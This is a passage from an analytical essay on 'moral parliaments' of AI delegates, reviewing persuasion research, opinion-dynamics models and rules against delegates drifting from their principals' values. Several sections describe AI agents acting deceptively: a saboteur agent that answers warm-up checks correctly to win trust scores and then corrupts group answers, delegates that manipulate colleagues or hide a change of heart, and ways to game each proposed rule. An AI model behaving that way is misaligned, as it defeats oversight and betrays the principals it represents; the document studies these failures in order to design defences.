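The welfare delegate's opponents can use its own method of step-by-step argument against it. Parfit reached the Repugnant Conclusion through a series of plausible steps, and philosophers such as Gustaf Arrhenius have since proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy certain short lists of plausible conditions. But a committed utilitarian can accept the bad result and keep the theory, because it still supplies an answer. Such attacks are more likely to put off the undecided than to convert the welfare delegates. They reduce the systematic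 side's advantage, at least if someone on the other side knows how to make them.

### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence that people hold moral views they can't defend comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. He and his colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. As Mercier and Sperber recount, most participants said this was wrong and gave an average of nine reasons each. The experimenter had an answer to every reason, but most participants still didn't change their minds, a reaction known as moral dumbfounding. Haidt concluded that moral reasoning mostly serves to justify intuitions people already have.

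Critics doubt that the participants had run out of reasons. Daniel Jacobson (2012) argued that the experimenter had dismissed good ones, such as the serious risk the siblings took with their relationship, even though it turned out well. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) found that many people didn't believe the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed. Mercier and Sperber add that an intuition that is hard to explain isn't necessarily irrational.

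The study supports the third premise of the argument about systematic theories if people's judgements do rest on something they can't state. But it counts against the second premise, because the participants kept their view even though they lost the argument. Delegates that behaved like them would lose very few seats to the welfare side, however badly they came across.

### Arguments the listener cannot refute

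Keeping a view after losing the argument can be sensible, even if it looks stubborn. Scott Alexander defends doing so in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in this field, and that he should trust the professors.

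Alexander gives a reason from probability theory. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence at all. The same goes for being unable to answer one:

new odds = old odds × (chance of having no reply if the conclusion is true) / (chance of having no reply if it is false)

Suppose the ancestor delegate thinks there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that the dead have no claims, and then hears an argument for this view that it can't answer.

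| Opponent | No reply if the conclusion is true | No reply if it is false | Confidence in the conclusion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Skilled | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Brilliant | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The delegate should therefore give the least weight to its failure to answer an argument when it faces the best debater. If it understands the subject well enough to judge the argument itself, that judgment is better evidence than its lack of a reply. Alexander says that he trusts his own reasoning in most other areas.

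A law student commenting on the essay gives a graver example than Velikovsky. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. The student found the arguments that lawyers and scientists had for it very convincing. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent, gave no reasons, and the student admits that Butler may just have been lucky.

Mercier and Sperber suggest another reason not to yield. People who can't answer an argument can reasonably assume that the experts they trust could. An ancestor delegate might think the same of the elders who taught its principals. It should then ask the elders, because this reason is much weaker if they have no answer either.

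Refusing to yield has a drawback, since a Liverpool slave merchant could have used the same defence against Wilberforce. Alexander accepts this. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, he considered some partial arguments for a refusal to engage that he had mocked as "fideism". One came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who gets emails from cranks every day.

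Holding firm has a smaller downside for a delegate than for a person. If the ancestor delegate holds firm, its principals can still hear the argument, change their minds and move their seats. It should send them any argument it can't answer, and keep voting as they asked until they reply.

### Do stated reasons persuade?

Some experiments suggest that stated reasons matter less than the second premise assumes. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". Some also read an argument for the advice.

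| Advice | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but adding an argument to it made no significant difference. Nobody judged the case without advice, so we can't tell from the study which recommendation moved people further. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports a similar result for everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. An AI model's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

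In both studies, people received advice that nobody challenged. In a parliament, an opponent would ask a delegate to justify its claims, and the delegate might lose support if it had no answer. There is some evidence that debate pushes speakers towards explicit argument. When Liu and colleagues had AI personas argue about relationship dilemmas, the personas made fewer appeals to emotion and to their own credibility as the debate went on. Personas with authoritarian politics appealed more to authority, but this didn't simply let their opponents win them over, since they also reached agreement less often.

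### Groups that accept more harm

In one study, discussion alone seems to have made language models' answers more utilitarian. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself. The groups were told to reach a consensus and talked for six rounds, after which each copy gave a final rating in private.

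In personal dilemmas, someone directly harms one person to help more people, for example by pushing a stranger off a bridge. Groups of models found such acts more acceptable than single models did. Being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 (β = 0.594, the change in log odds). All six models moved in this direction, although GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas, where someone flips a switch instead of pushing, ratings did not change significantly.

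Keshmirian and colleagues reproduce a discussion that illustrates how this can happen. Two agents consider a wartime dilemma in which an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children in an experiment unless the parent hands over one. The agents' ratings of the parent's choice rose from 2 to 3, then 4, then 5, where they stayed. Each agent praised what the other had just said and added another reason for leniency, such as duress or "moral resilience". They mentioned the life saved, but neither defended a principle about maximising welfare. In this case at least, two agreeable agents seem to have talked each other into excusing the parent, without either winning a utilitarian argument.

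There are further reasons not to apply the result to opposed delegates:

- The agents were copies of one model, so nobody in the group had a different morality to defend.
- They had instructions to agree, while a delegate has a principal who may prefer no agreement.
- Single models answered once, but groups had six rounds. Some of the shift may come from the extra thinking, and there was no condition in which one model reconsidered alone for as long.

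Keshmirian and colleagues say groups with mixed starting positions need testing. Language models may also agree too readily. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite research in which groups of models converged more strongly than groups of people.

Human groups may shift as well. In earlier experiments with people, Keshmirian found that groups were more utilitarian than individuals, but members returned to stricter judgements when asked alone afterwards, so they had changed their votes without changing their values. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025) found that groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did and just as much weight to moral norms. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that AI groups work differently, becoming either less sensitive to norms or more impartial. Their evidence is mixed, because the pooled results for the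 six models resembled the human pattern and the models differed a great deal from each other.

Other researchers haven't found that people become more utilitarian in groups. Germar, in *Compromising on Moral Issues*, reports two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. The groups moved towards whatever most of their members already thought, and this time the change carried over into people's later private judgements.

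Research on conformity gives even less support to the idea that utilitarian views spread more easily. *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (Bostyn and Roets, 2017) found that people conform to majorities who judge by moral rules but not to majorities who judge by consequences. *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research* (Hennig and Rebholz, 2022) points out that this study recorded judgements only after people had seen the majority's view. *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity* (Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory) found that when people saw other participants' ratings, those with utilitarian leanings conformed more, so having a system didn't make them harder to sway. Marginal Revolution's *Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022) suggests that utilitarians may converge because they share a method, as people doing arithmetic do.

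### Two programmed advocates

A fairer comparison would give each side an advocate. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from utilitarian principles and the other from deontological ones, which forbid some acts whatever their results. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

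In half the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the best outcome. In the other half it doesn't, so utilitarians and deontologists should both reject it. This allows the researchers to estimate two separate tendencies:

U = (share of harmful acts rejected when they don't produce the best outcome) − (share rejected when they do)

D = (share rejected when they do produce the best outcome) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when they don't lead to a better overall outcome, and four out of ten when they do, has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Because the two scores are separate, people can become more utilitarian without caring less about harm, and this is roughly what happened.

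Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other about the same. The two immediate effects were equally large by the study's measure, and both were still present two weeks later. Only the deontological shift had faded significantly by then, but Lyu and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether it faded faster than the utilitarian one.

A second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group and asked about 11 new policies, including compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and legal euthanasia. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect on any of them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are, while people who care about consequences still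 disagree about what the consequences will be.

If this explanation is correct, it also weakens the first premise. A utilitarian can always say what kind of reason would settle a question, but may need facts that nobody has. The welfare delegates can't tell whether the reservoir is worth building until someone estimates how much water the city will need.

The study provides no evidence that utilitarians make better advocates, and outside the dilemmas the deontological chatbot had more influence. But both chatbots argued from explicit principles, so the experiment compared two systematic views and left out the unsystematic kind of morality that is supposed to lose arguments. Neither chatbot debated an opponent, either. A direct test would add a third advocate that argued from customs and particular cases, and would have listeners hear it debate each of the other two.

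### Taking advantage of silence

There is fairly little evidence that systematic theories win more arguments than they should, but a single welfare delegate can still take advantage of a colleague who cannot find a reply. Whether that is manipulation depends on what the welfare delegate believes and how it treats the colleague's silence.

If the welfare delegate believes its three principles and knows of no good objection, it is persuading honestly, even if its listener can't put a reply into words. If it realises that the deathbed promise defeats its argument and makes the argument anyway, it is manipulating, like the delegate that bluffed about water prices despite a flaw in its argument. The case is harder if the delegate knows about the promise but thinks it has an answer. As an advocate, it needn't raise the objection itself, but it would be manipulating if it rushed the vote before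 anyone else could.

The welfare delegate can also misuse its colleague's silence. "You can't tell me which principle is wrong, so you have to give up the graves" is a bad argument, since the colleague could reasonably doubt all four claims a little. If the welfare delegate knows this and makes the argument anyway, it is manipulating its colleague, even if all its principles are true.

An ancestor delegate with no good reasons could claim that its wisdom is too deep for words. Oakeshott's example of the cook suggests a way to check, because a cook who can't put his knowledge into words can still show it by cooking. The parliament could give the delegate ten unfamiliar burial cases and compare its verdicts with those of experienced members of the tradition, who judge the same cases separately. If the verdicts match, the delegate has learned something about how its principals judge. This wouldn't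 show that they judge well, since people who share a prejudice would also give matching verdicts.

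## Capture, and rules that permit argument while limiting it

Suppose an ancestor delegate fails this test, and its verdicts on the ten burial cases now match the welfare side's. Its principals no longer have a delegate representing their values, but we can't tell from the result how this happened. Capture is an outcome that manipulation can bring about, but either can occur without the other.

| Influence on the ancestor delegate | It keeps its principals' values | It adopts the welfare side's values |
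|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | It hears the case about the paupers' graves and starts protecting those graves too | The same case convinces it that no grave matters in itself |
| Manipulation | It checks the city's water supply and ignores the invented drought | Three weeks of drought stories leave it caring only about the living |

Manipulation can also lose a principal a vote without capture, as when forged parish records lead a delegate to vote for the reservoir. Limiting value shifts would therefore not prevent forgery, and honest capture could still happen under a ban on manipulation.

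One can measure capture in seats by scoring each ancestor delegate from 0, where it judges exactly as its principals do, to 1, where it judges exactly as the welfare side does. If 20 of the 35 delegates move to 1, their principals have lost 20 seats. If all 35 move to 0.43, the principals have lost about 15 seats' worth of influence, even though no delegate has openly changed sides. The zero point must follow the principals' current values, because a delegate that changes its mind along with its principals still represents them.

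### When the better argument wins the seat

There is a serious case for allowing capture when a good argument causes it. Suppose a delegate in a parliament in 1790 represents slave owners and admits that Wilberforce is right. Most people today would want that delegate to vote for abolition, whatever the slave owners thought. A rule that returned the seat to the owners would protect an evil view from the better argument.

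But the main fault in that parliament is the allocation of seats. If a view deserves no influence, the people who set up the parliament shouldn't give it seats and then hope that its delegates defect. Defections can also go the other way. A parliament that lets Wilberforce keep a delegate he has converted must let a gifted apologist for slavery do the same, because its members disagree about which of the two has the better case.

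Preventing capture doesn't have to silence a good argument, since the delegate can still pass it on to its principals. This takes time, and the argument won't win the votes of principals who refuse to listen. These drawbacks are greatest when a decision is urgent or when nobody can ask the principals, as with future generations. For a reservoir that will last a century, a delay of a few weeks seems worth it.

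### A speaker who never moves

Two simple models show how far a delegate might drift. In the first, which takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, each delegate's new position is a weighted average of its own position and those of the delegates it listens to. Suppose an ancestor delegate starts at 0 and listens to a welfare delegate who stays at 1 whatever happens. If the listener gives the speaker weight w, then in each round

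new position = (1 − w) × old position + w × 1

With w = 0.5, the listener moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and passes 0.99 in the seventh round. If it distrusts the speaker and sets w at 0.01, it still ends up at 1, but it needs 69 rounds to get halfway. If the speaker were equally willing to listen, the two would meet in the middle, so the one-sided result comes from the speaker's refusal to move, not from the quality of its case.

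The second model comes from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. It adds a permanent pull towards the listener's starting view, which the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes as a fixed private opinion behind the changing one that the listener expresses. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how open the listener is to influence. In each round, the listener gives a share λ to the average from the first model and keeps a share 1 − λ of its starting view. Since it started at 0, its position stops changing when

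x = λ × [(1 − w)x + w]

which gives

x = λw / (1 − λ(1 − w))

| Weight given to the speaker (w) | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 (DeGroot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |

When λ is 0.6, a listener that gives the speaker half its attention stops at 0.43, and more attention cannot move it past 0.6.

In the valley case, suppose that a delegate at position x blends the two sides' ratings of the options, and that the two rating scales are comparable. The ancestor side rates the untouched valley 1, the small dam 0.8 and flooding 0. The welfare side rates them 0, 0.5 and 1. The delegate then prefers the untouched valley up to about x = 0.29, the small dam between there and about 0.62, and flooding above that. A delegate with λ = 0.6 would never come to favour flooding.

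The ancestor principals could still lose a good deal. If all 35 of their delegates stop at 0.43, those delegates favour the small dam, so the lottery that follows failed talks now gives the small dam a 35% chance and the untouched valley only 25%. The welfare side can therefore hold out for more, and the bargaining formula selects a 25% chance of flooding and a 75% chance of the small dam. The ancestor principals rate that result at about 0.60. With loyal delegates, they would have got the small dam for certain, which they rate at 0.8.

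The limit also applies when the speaker is right. A delegate that sees proof that the graves are empty shouldn't stop 43% of the way to believing it. A parliament could avoid this by limiting only changes in values, but the limit would still weaken a sound moral argument, and the delegate couldn't make an exception for it.

### One seat with the influence of two

The second model also offers a way to measure unequal influence in a group. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group's average final opinion is a weighted average of its members' initial opinions. Each member's weight is its share of influence over the outcome, which one can compare with its share of the seats.

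Suppose six delegates have one seat each, all have λ = 0.6, and each gives equal attention to everyone in the group, including themselves. Each then has a one-sixth share of the outcome, or about 17%. If one delegate refuses to move, its share rises to 33%, equivalent to two seats, and the others fall to about 13% each. Calculating these shares doesn't require judging the arguments, which is useful in a parliament that disagrees about them, but the result would be the same whether the delegate who refused to move was a lone fanatic or the only one who had understood the problem.

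Abedini and colleagues fitted the model to ten-round debates among language models from six families. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' reported beliefs, depending on the model and the task. The debates were over common-sense questions and which software tool suits a task. These questions have correct answers, so the model may fit debates about the dead less well.

### How firmly AI delegates hold their starting views

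An AI delegate's natural openness may be far above 0.6. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated λ from 20-round discussions within groups of five identical agents about what kind of person the fictional Noah is. The estimates ran from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. At those values, a listener that gave an immovable speaker half its attention would settle between 0.70 and 0.96, well past the point where an ancestor delegate starts to favour flooding. But agents may care more about a value their instructions tell them to defend than about Noah, and so be less open when discussing it.

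However, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found that agents were only weakly anchored to their starting views on contested topics too. They gave 30 agents a range of views on climate change, vaccines or gun control and let them exchange posts. Across three model families, the weight on an agent's starting view never exceeded 0.04 per step, although the prompts kept reminding agents of that view. A pull towards a single opinion, the same for every agent, had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37. Adding this pull to standard models of opinion change cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

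Taken at face value, the weights for Llama 3.1 on gun control imply that a group starting unanimously at −1, the most opposed position, would settle at about 0.63, on the other side of the question, even though no member would have argued for that position at the start. Probine and colleagues don't claim to know what causes this shared pull, which could come from the models' training, the wording of the prompts or the study's method of measuring opinions. If it comes from training, rules about debate will do little to stop it, because an ancestor delegate could drift to the model's default view even in a chamber where everyone behaved perfectly.

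A designer could build stronger anchoring into the delegate. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a layer that updates an agent's belief by a formula much like Friedkin and Johnsen's, with an adjustable setting for stubbornness. The chosen setting could be inferred from the agents' behaviour, though each of the four models distorted opinions in its own way when agents communicated them in language.

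Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler suggest another method in their proposal for "automated parliaments" of language models. Each delegate has an editor, which revises the answers under discussion, and an evaluator, which scores how well the result fits the delegate's moral theory. The editor earns a bonus for producing the most popular answer only if its own evaluator's score is above a threshold. This is meant to discourage "people pleasers", delegates that win approval by giving up their own theory. They tested only the scoring, on 20 moral questions, so nobody knows whether the threshold would work in a debate. An editor could learn to concede as much of its theory as possible while keeping its score just above the threshold.

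### Drift over many sessions

A limit that works in one debate can fail over several. If a delegate with λ = 0.6 and w = 0.5 treats the position it reached last time as its new starting view, each session closes 43% of the remaining distance:

| Sessions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate's position | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

In the second session, the delegate comes to prefer flooding. Tian and Wang (2016), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, prove a more general result. Agents who hold on to their starting views usually can't reach full agreement on one issue, but they can over a series of issues if their opinions on each affect where they start on the next. A drift limit therefore has to pull the delegate back to its principal's values at the start of every session, not to its own last position.

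### Eight rules

A parliament has options besides limiting drift. The table compares eight rules by what each mainly stops, what good persuasion it also blocks, and how someone could get around it.

| Rule | Mainly stops | Good persuasion it loses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats keep their original values | Capture of any kind | Value changes the principals would welcome | Hide a change of heart and accept bad deals |
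| Debate may change factual beliefs only | Value shifts | Moral insight, and help with gaps in a principal's values | Present a moral claim as a fact |
| Limits on drift | Complete conversions | Part of every sound moral argument | Push a little in each session |
| Ratification by principals | Shifts that informed principals reject | Arguments they have no time to hear | Persuade the principals too, or exhaust them with requests |
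| Private first votes | Copying the first speaker or the crowd | Some, if delegates cling to their first vote | Agree on the votes beforehand |
| Equal time and rotating order | Advantages from speaking first or most | Arguments that take a long time to explain | Split one view into several |
| Shared advocates | Defeat for lack of a good speaker | Very little | Lend the other side an advocate who distorts its view |
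| Bans on listed tactics | Forgery, harassment and some threats | Honest speech that resembles a banned tactic | Invent a new tactic, or accuse an honest opponent |

To prevent capture, the first rule has to attach values to the seats themselves and have the parliament replace any delegate that no longer holds its seat's values. Fixing the number of seats isn't enough, because the ancestor view still had 35 seats after it lost 20 delegates. Replacement is easy with AI delegates, because the parliament can start a fresh copy from the principal's instructions and give it whatever facts the old one learned. The copy won't have the drift that built up over earlier sessions. Hidden converts remain a problem, but comparing each delegate's answers to the private questions with its principal's should find many of them.

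Ratification has the same weaknesses as any other test that relies on the principal's endorsement, and it takes effort. Few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents, so the parliament should let a value shift lapse unless the principals approve it.

Private first votes stop a delegate from waiting to hear what everybody else thinks, which seems to have made a large difference to GPT-4.1. The parliament should probably keep the result private too. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models a series of discussions, with a vote before each whose result everyone learns. In the model, anyone whose opinion is too far from the result refuses to change it in the next discussion.

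In their example, one of five agents starts at 1 and the other four start at 0. If everyone is always willing to compromise, the group settles at 0.2. When the votes are published, the dissenter learns that it has lost badly and holds its ground, while the others move to 0.64. The dissenter is then close enough to the result to start compromising, and all five settle at 5/7, or about 0.71. If the dissenter were less tolerant and held its ground for a second discussion, the same equations would give about 0.90. Real delegates may not behave like this mathematical model, but it shows how a published vote could reward the delegate least willing to compromise after losing.

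An equal-time rule must specify whether each view or each delegate gets an equal share. If every view gets an hour, the welfare delegates can register cheap water, public health and jobs as three views and speak for three hours. Allocating time by seats removes the incentive to split a view this way, but it gives the 25 consent delegates much less time than the 40 welfare delegates, even though their view may be harder to explain.

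It also matters who passes on the messages. Abedini and colleagues put one agent, told to defend a wrong answer, into groups of six. When every message passed through that agent, it turned correct answers into wrong ones 65% of the time. The figure was 33% when all the agents could hear each other, and 24% when the agent defending the wrong answer could speak only to a central agent. Giving every delegate in a parliament ten minutes to speak therefore does little to equalise their influence if a welfare delegate then writes the summary.

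Shared advocates would be skilled speakers whom the parliament lends to any side that needs one. A good advocate would have thought of the deathbed promise before the vote. But an advocate might make an unsystematic view easier to defend by turning it into a different view, such as by telling the chamber that the dead have "interests" when the principals believe only that one shouldn't disturb one's dead grandmother. The principals should therefore approve the case before the advocate presents it, and the advocate shouldn't have a vote.

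### Voting to leave some values out

None of these rules protects anybody if the parliament can vote to build a successor that leaves some values out. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reported that no voting rule had reliably prevented this. The only other option the participant saw was a special rule for successors, but they thought it would be hard to define a successor without leaving loopholes. For example, the welfare and consent delegates could give a water company permanent control of the valley under a charter that doesn't mention graves, without building anything that looks like a new parliament.

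A reply in the same thread compared this to a majority forming a permanent voting bloc. It suggested that delegates might agree never to vote for such proposals before they know who will be able to make one. An example shows why they might or might not agree. Suppose there are three sides, and a side with share p of the influence values the result at √p, as on the curve used earlier for bargaining. Any two sides can outvote the third and divide its share in proportion to their own.

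| | Everyone stays in | Any pair is equally likely to exclude the third side | Welfare and consent exclude the ancestor side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (40 seats) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Ancestor (35 seats) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Consent (25 seats) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

If nobody knows which pair will act first, all three sides do better under a ban. But once the welfare and consent delegates know they will act first, both prefer the lockout. According to the reply, some delegates wouldn't sign if they expected to get the first chance. The delegates should therefore adopt the ban in the founding rules, before anybody has allies.

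Capture makes the problem worse. If the welfare side converts 20 ancestor delegates, it has 60 votes and can exclude both other sides under majority rule. The ancestor principals could later refuse to ratify the conversions, but they would have no seats left to take back. The ban should cover any decision that permanently reduces a side's influence, whatever the proposal is called, unless that side's principals, rather than its delegates, consent. This requirement could also block sensible changes, such as removing a view that no longer has any followers. An exception for views without principals would solve that problem, but it would not work for moral theories, which never had principals who could consent.

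### Blind rules and partial judges

Rules that ignore the content of arguments are easy to apply and don't openly favour anyone. But a drift limit restricts the argument about the paupers' graves as much as the one about the invented drought. A rule based on content could allow the first and exclude the second, but someone would have to judge the arguments. A judge who thinks the dead have no claims would consider an hour on the flooded graveyard sentimental padding, while one who tends her own family's graves may think it the most relevant speech of the week. By appointing either judge, a parliament would largely decide the question before the debate begins.

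Newberry and Ord call the moral parliament a "value-neutral crucible", but concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Even rules that ignore the content of views predictably favour some over others. Drift limits favour whichever views held the most seats at the start, and short speaking times favour views that can be explained in a few sentences.

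One solution might be to judge speakers by their record instead of judging each argument. Abedini and colleagues tried this by asking agents questions with known answers, giving each agent a trust score based on its accuracy, and telling the others to rely mainly on those scores. The table shows how often the saboteur turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
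| No trust scores | 9% | 22% |
| Scores from ten warm-up questions | 2% | 3% |
| The same, but the saboteur answers the warm-up questions correctly | 95% | 61% |
| The same saboteur, with random checks afterwards | 15% | 8% |

The scores worked well until the saboteur learned to behave during the warm-up, and then they were much worse than nothing, because the other agents had instructions to trust it. Random checks repaired most of the damage. (The saboteur knew exactly which questions were part of the warm-up, which is a worst case.)

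A moral parliament could use scores like these for claims about rainfall or construction costs, but not for claims about what the living owe the dead, because nobody can check those. A welfare delegate with a perfect record on rainfall could also gain undeserved trust when it argues about graves. If the parliament uses trust scores at all, it should keep a separate score for each subject and show none in debates about values.

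### A procedure for the reservoir

The dilemma is hardest if one judge has to assess every argument on everybody's behalf. A parliament can divide the work. Outside examiners can check facts, and each group of principals can judge moral arguments for its own seats only. The ancestor principals' values would then decide what happens to the ancestor seats. In the reservoir parliament, this might work as follows:

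1. Before the debate, principals answer some questions in private, and delegates record a first vote that nobody publishes. All sides also agree on how to check the kinds of factual claim they expect, before they know whom the answers will favour.
2. The delegates debate in rotating order, with a shared advocate for the ancestor side. Any delegate may change its vote because of a fact that has passed the agreed check.
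3. The principals' questions then go to the delegates. If an ancestor delegate's values have shifted, a fresh delegate takes over its seat and votes by the principals' values.
4. The principals hear how the shift happened, and then the arguments for and against the new view. Those who accept it can move their share of the seats.
5. After a month, the parliament bargains and votes. Any seat whose principals haven't answered keeps its original values.

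The fifth step prevents delay from favouring whoever likes the valley as it is. Principals who never reply lose the chance to approve a new view, but they can't delay the reservoir.

| Influence on the ancestor delegates | One drift limit for everything | One judge for every argument | The procedure above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine parish records | They half believe them | The judge admits them | They act on them after the check |
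| The case about the paupers' graves | It moves them part of the way | It depends what the judge thinks about the dead | Their principals decide |
| The invented drought | It moves them part of the way | The judge probably excludes it | The check exposes it, and fresh delegates replace any it converted |
| Drift towards the model's default view | The limit slows it | The judge has no argument to assess | The private questions reveal it |

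Suppose the welfare side converts 20 ancestor delegates with an honest argument, and 1,000 of the 3,500 ancestor principals accept the argument when they hear it. Ten seats move to the welfare side, leaving each side with 50. The bargaining formula then selects a 19% chance of flooding and an 81% chance of the small dam. The chance of flooding would have been 38% if all 20 conversions had counted, and zero if none had. The remaining ancestor principals are worse off than before the debate, because their expected value falls from 0.8 to 0.65. But this happens because other people in their group changed their minds, and they have no claim to those people's seats.

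The procedure would take a lot of work for small decisions, so a parliament might reserve the fourth step for decisions it can't undo, such as flooding a graveyard. Skilled persuaders would probably also shift time from the delegates to the 3,500 principals. The principals are easier to reach one at a time and have no advocate with them when a stranger makes a friendly call about water.
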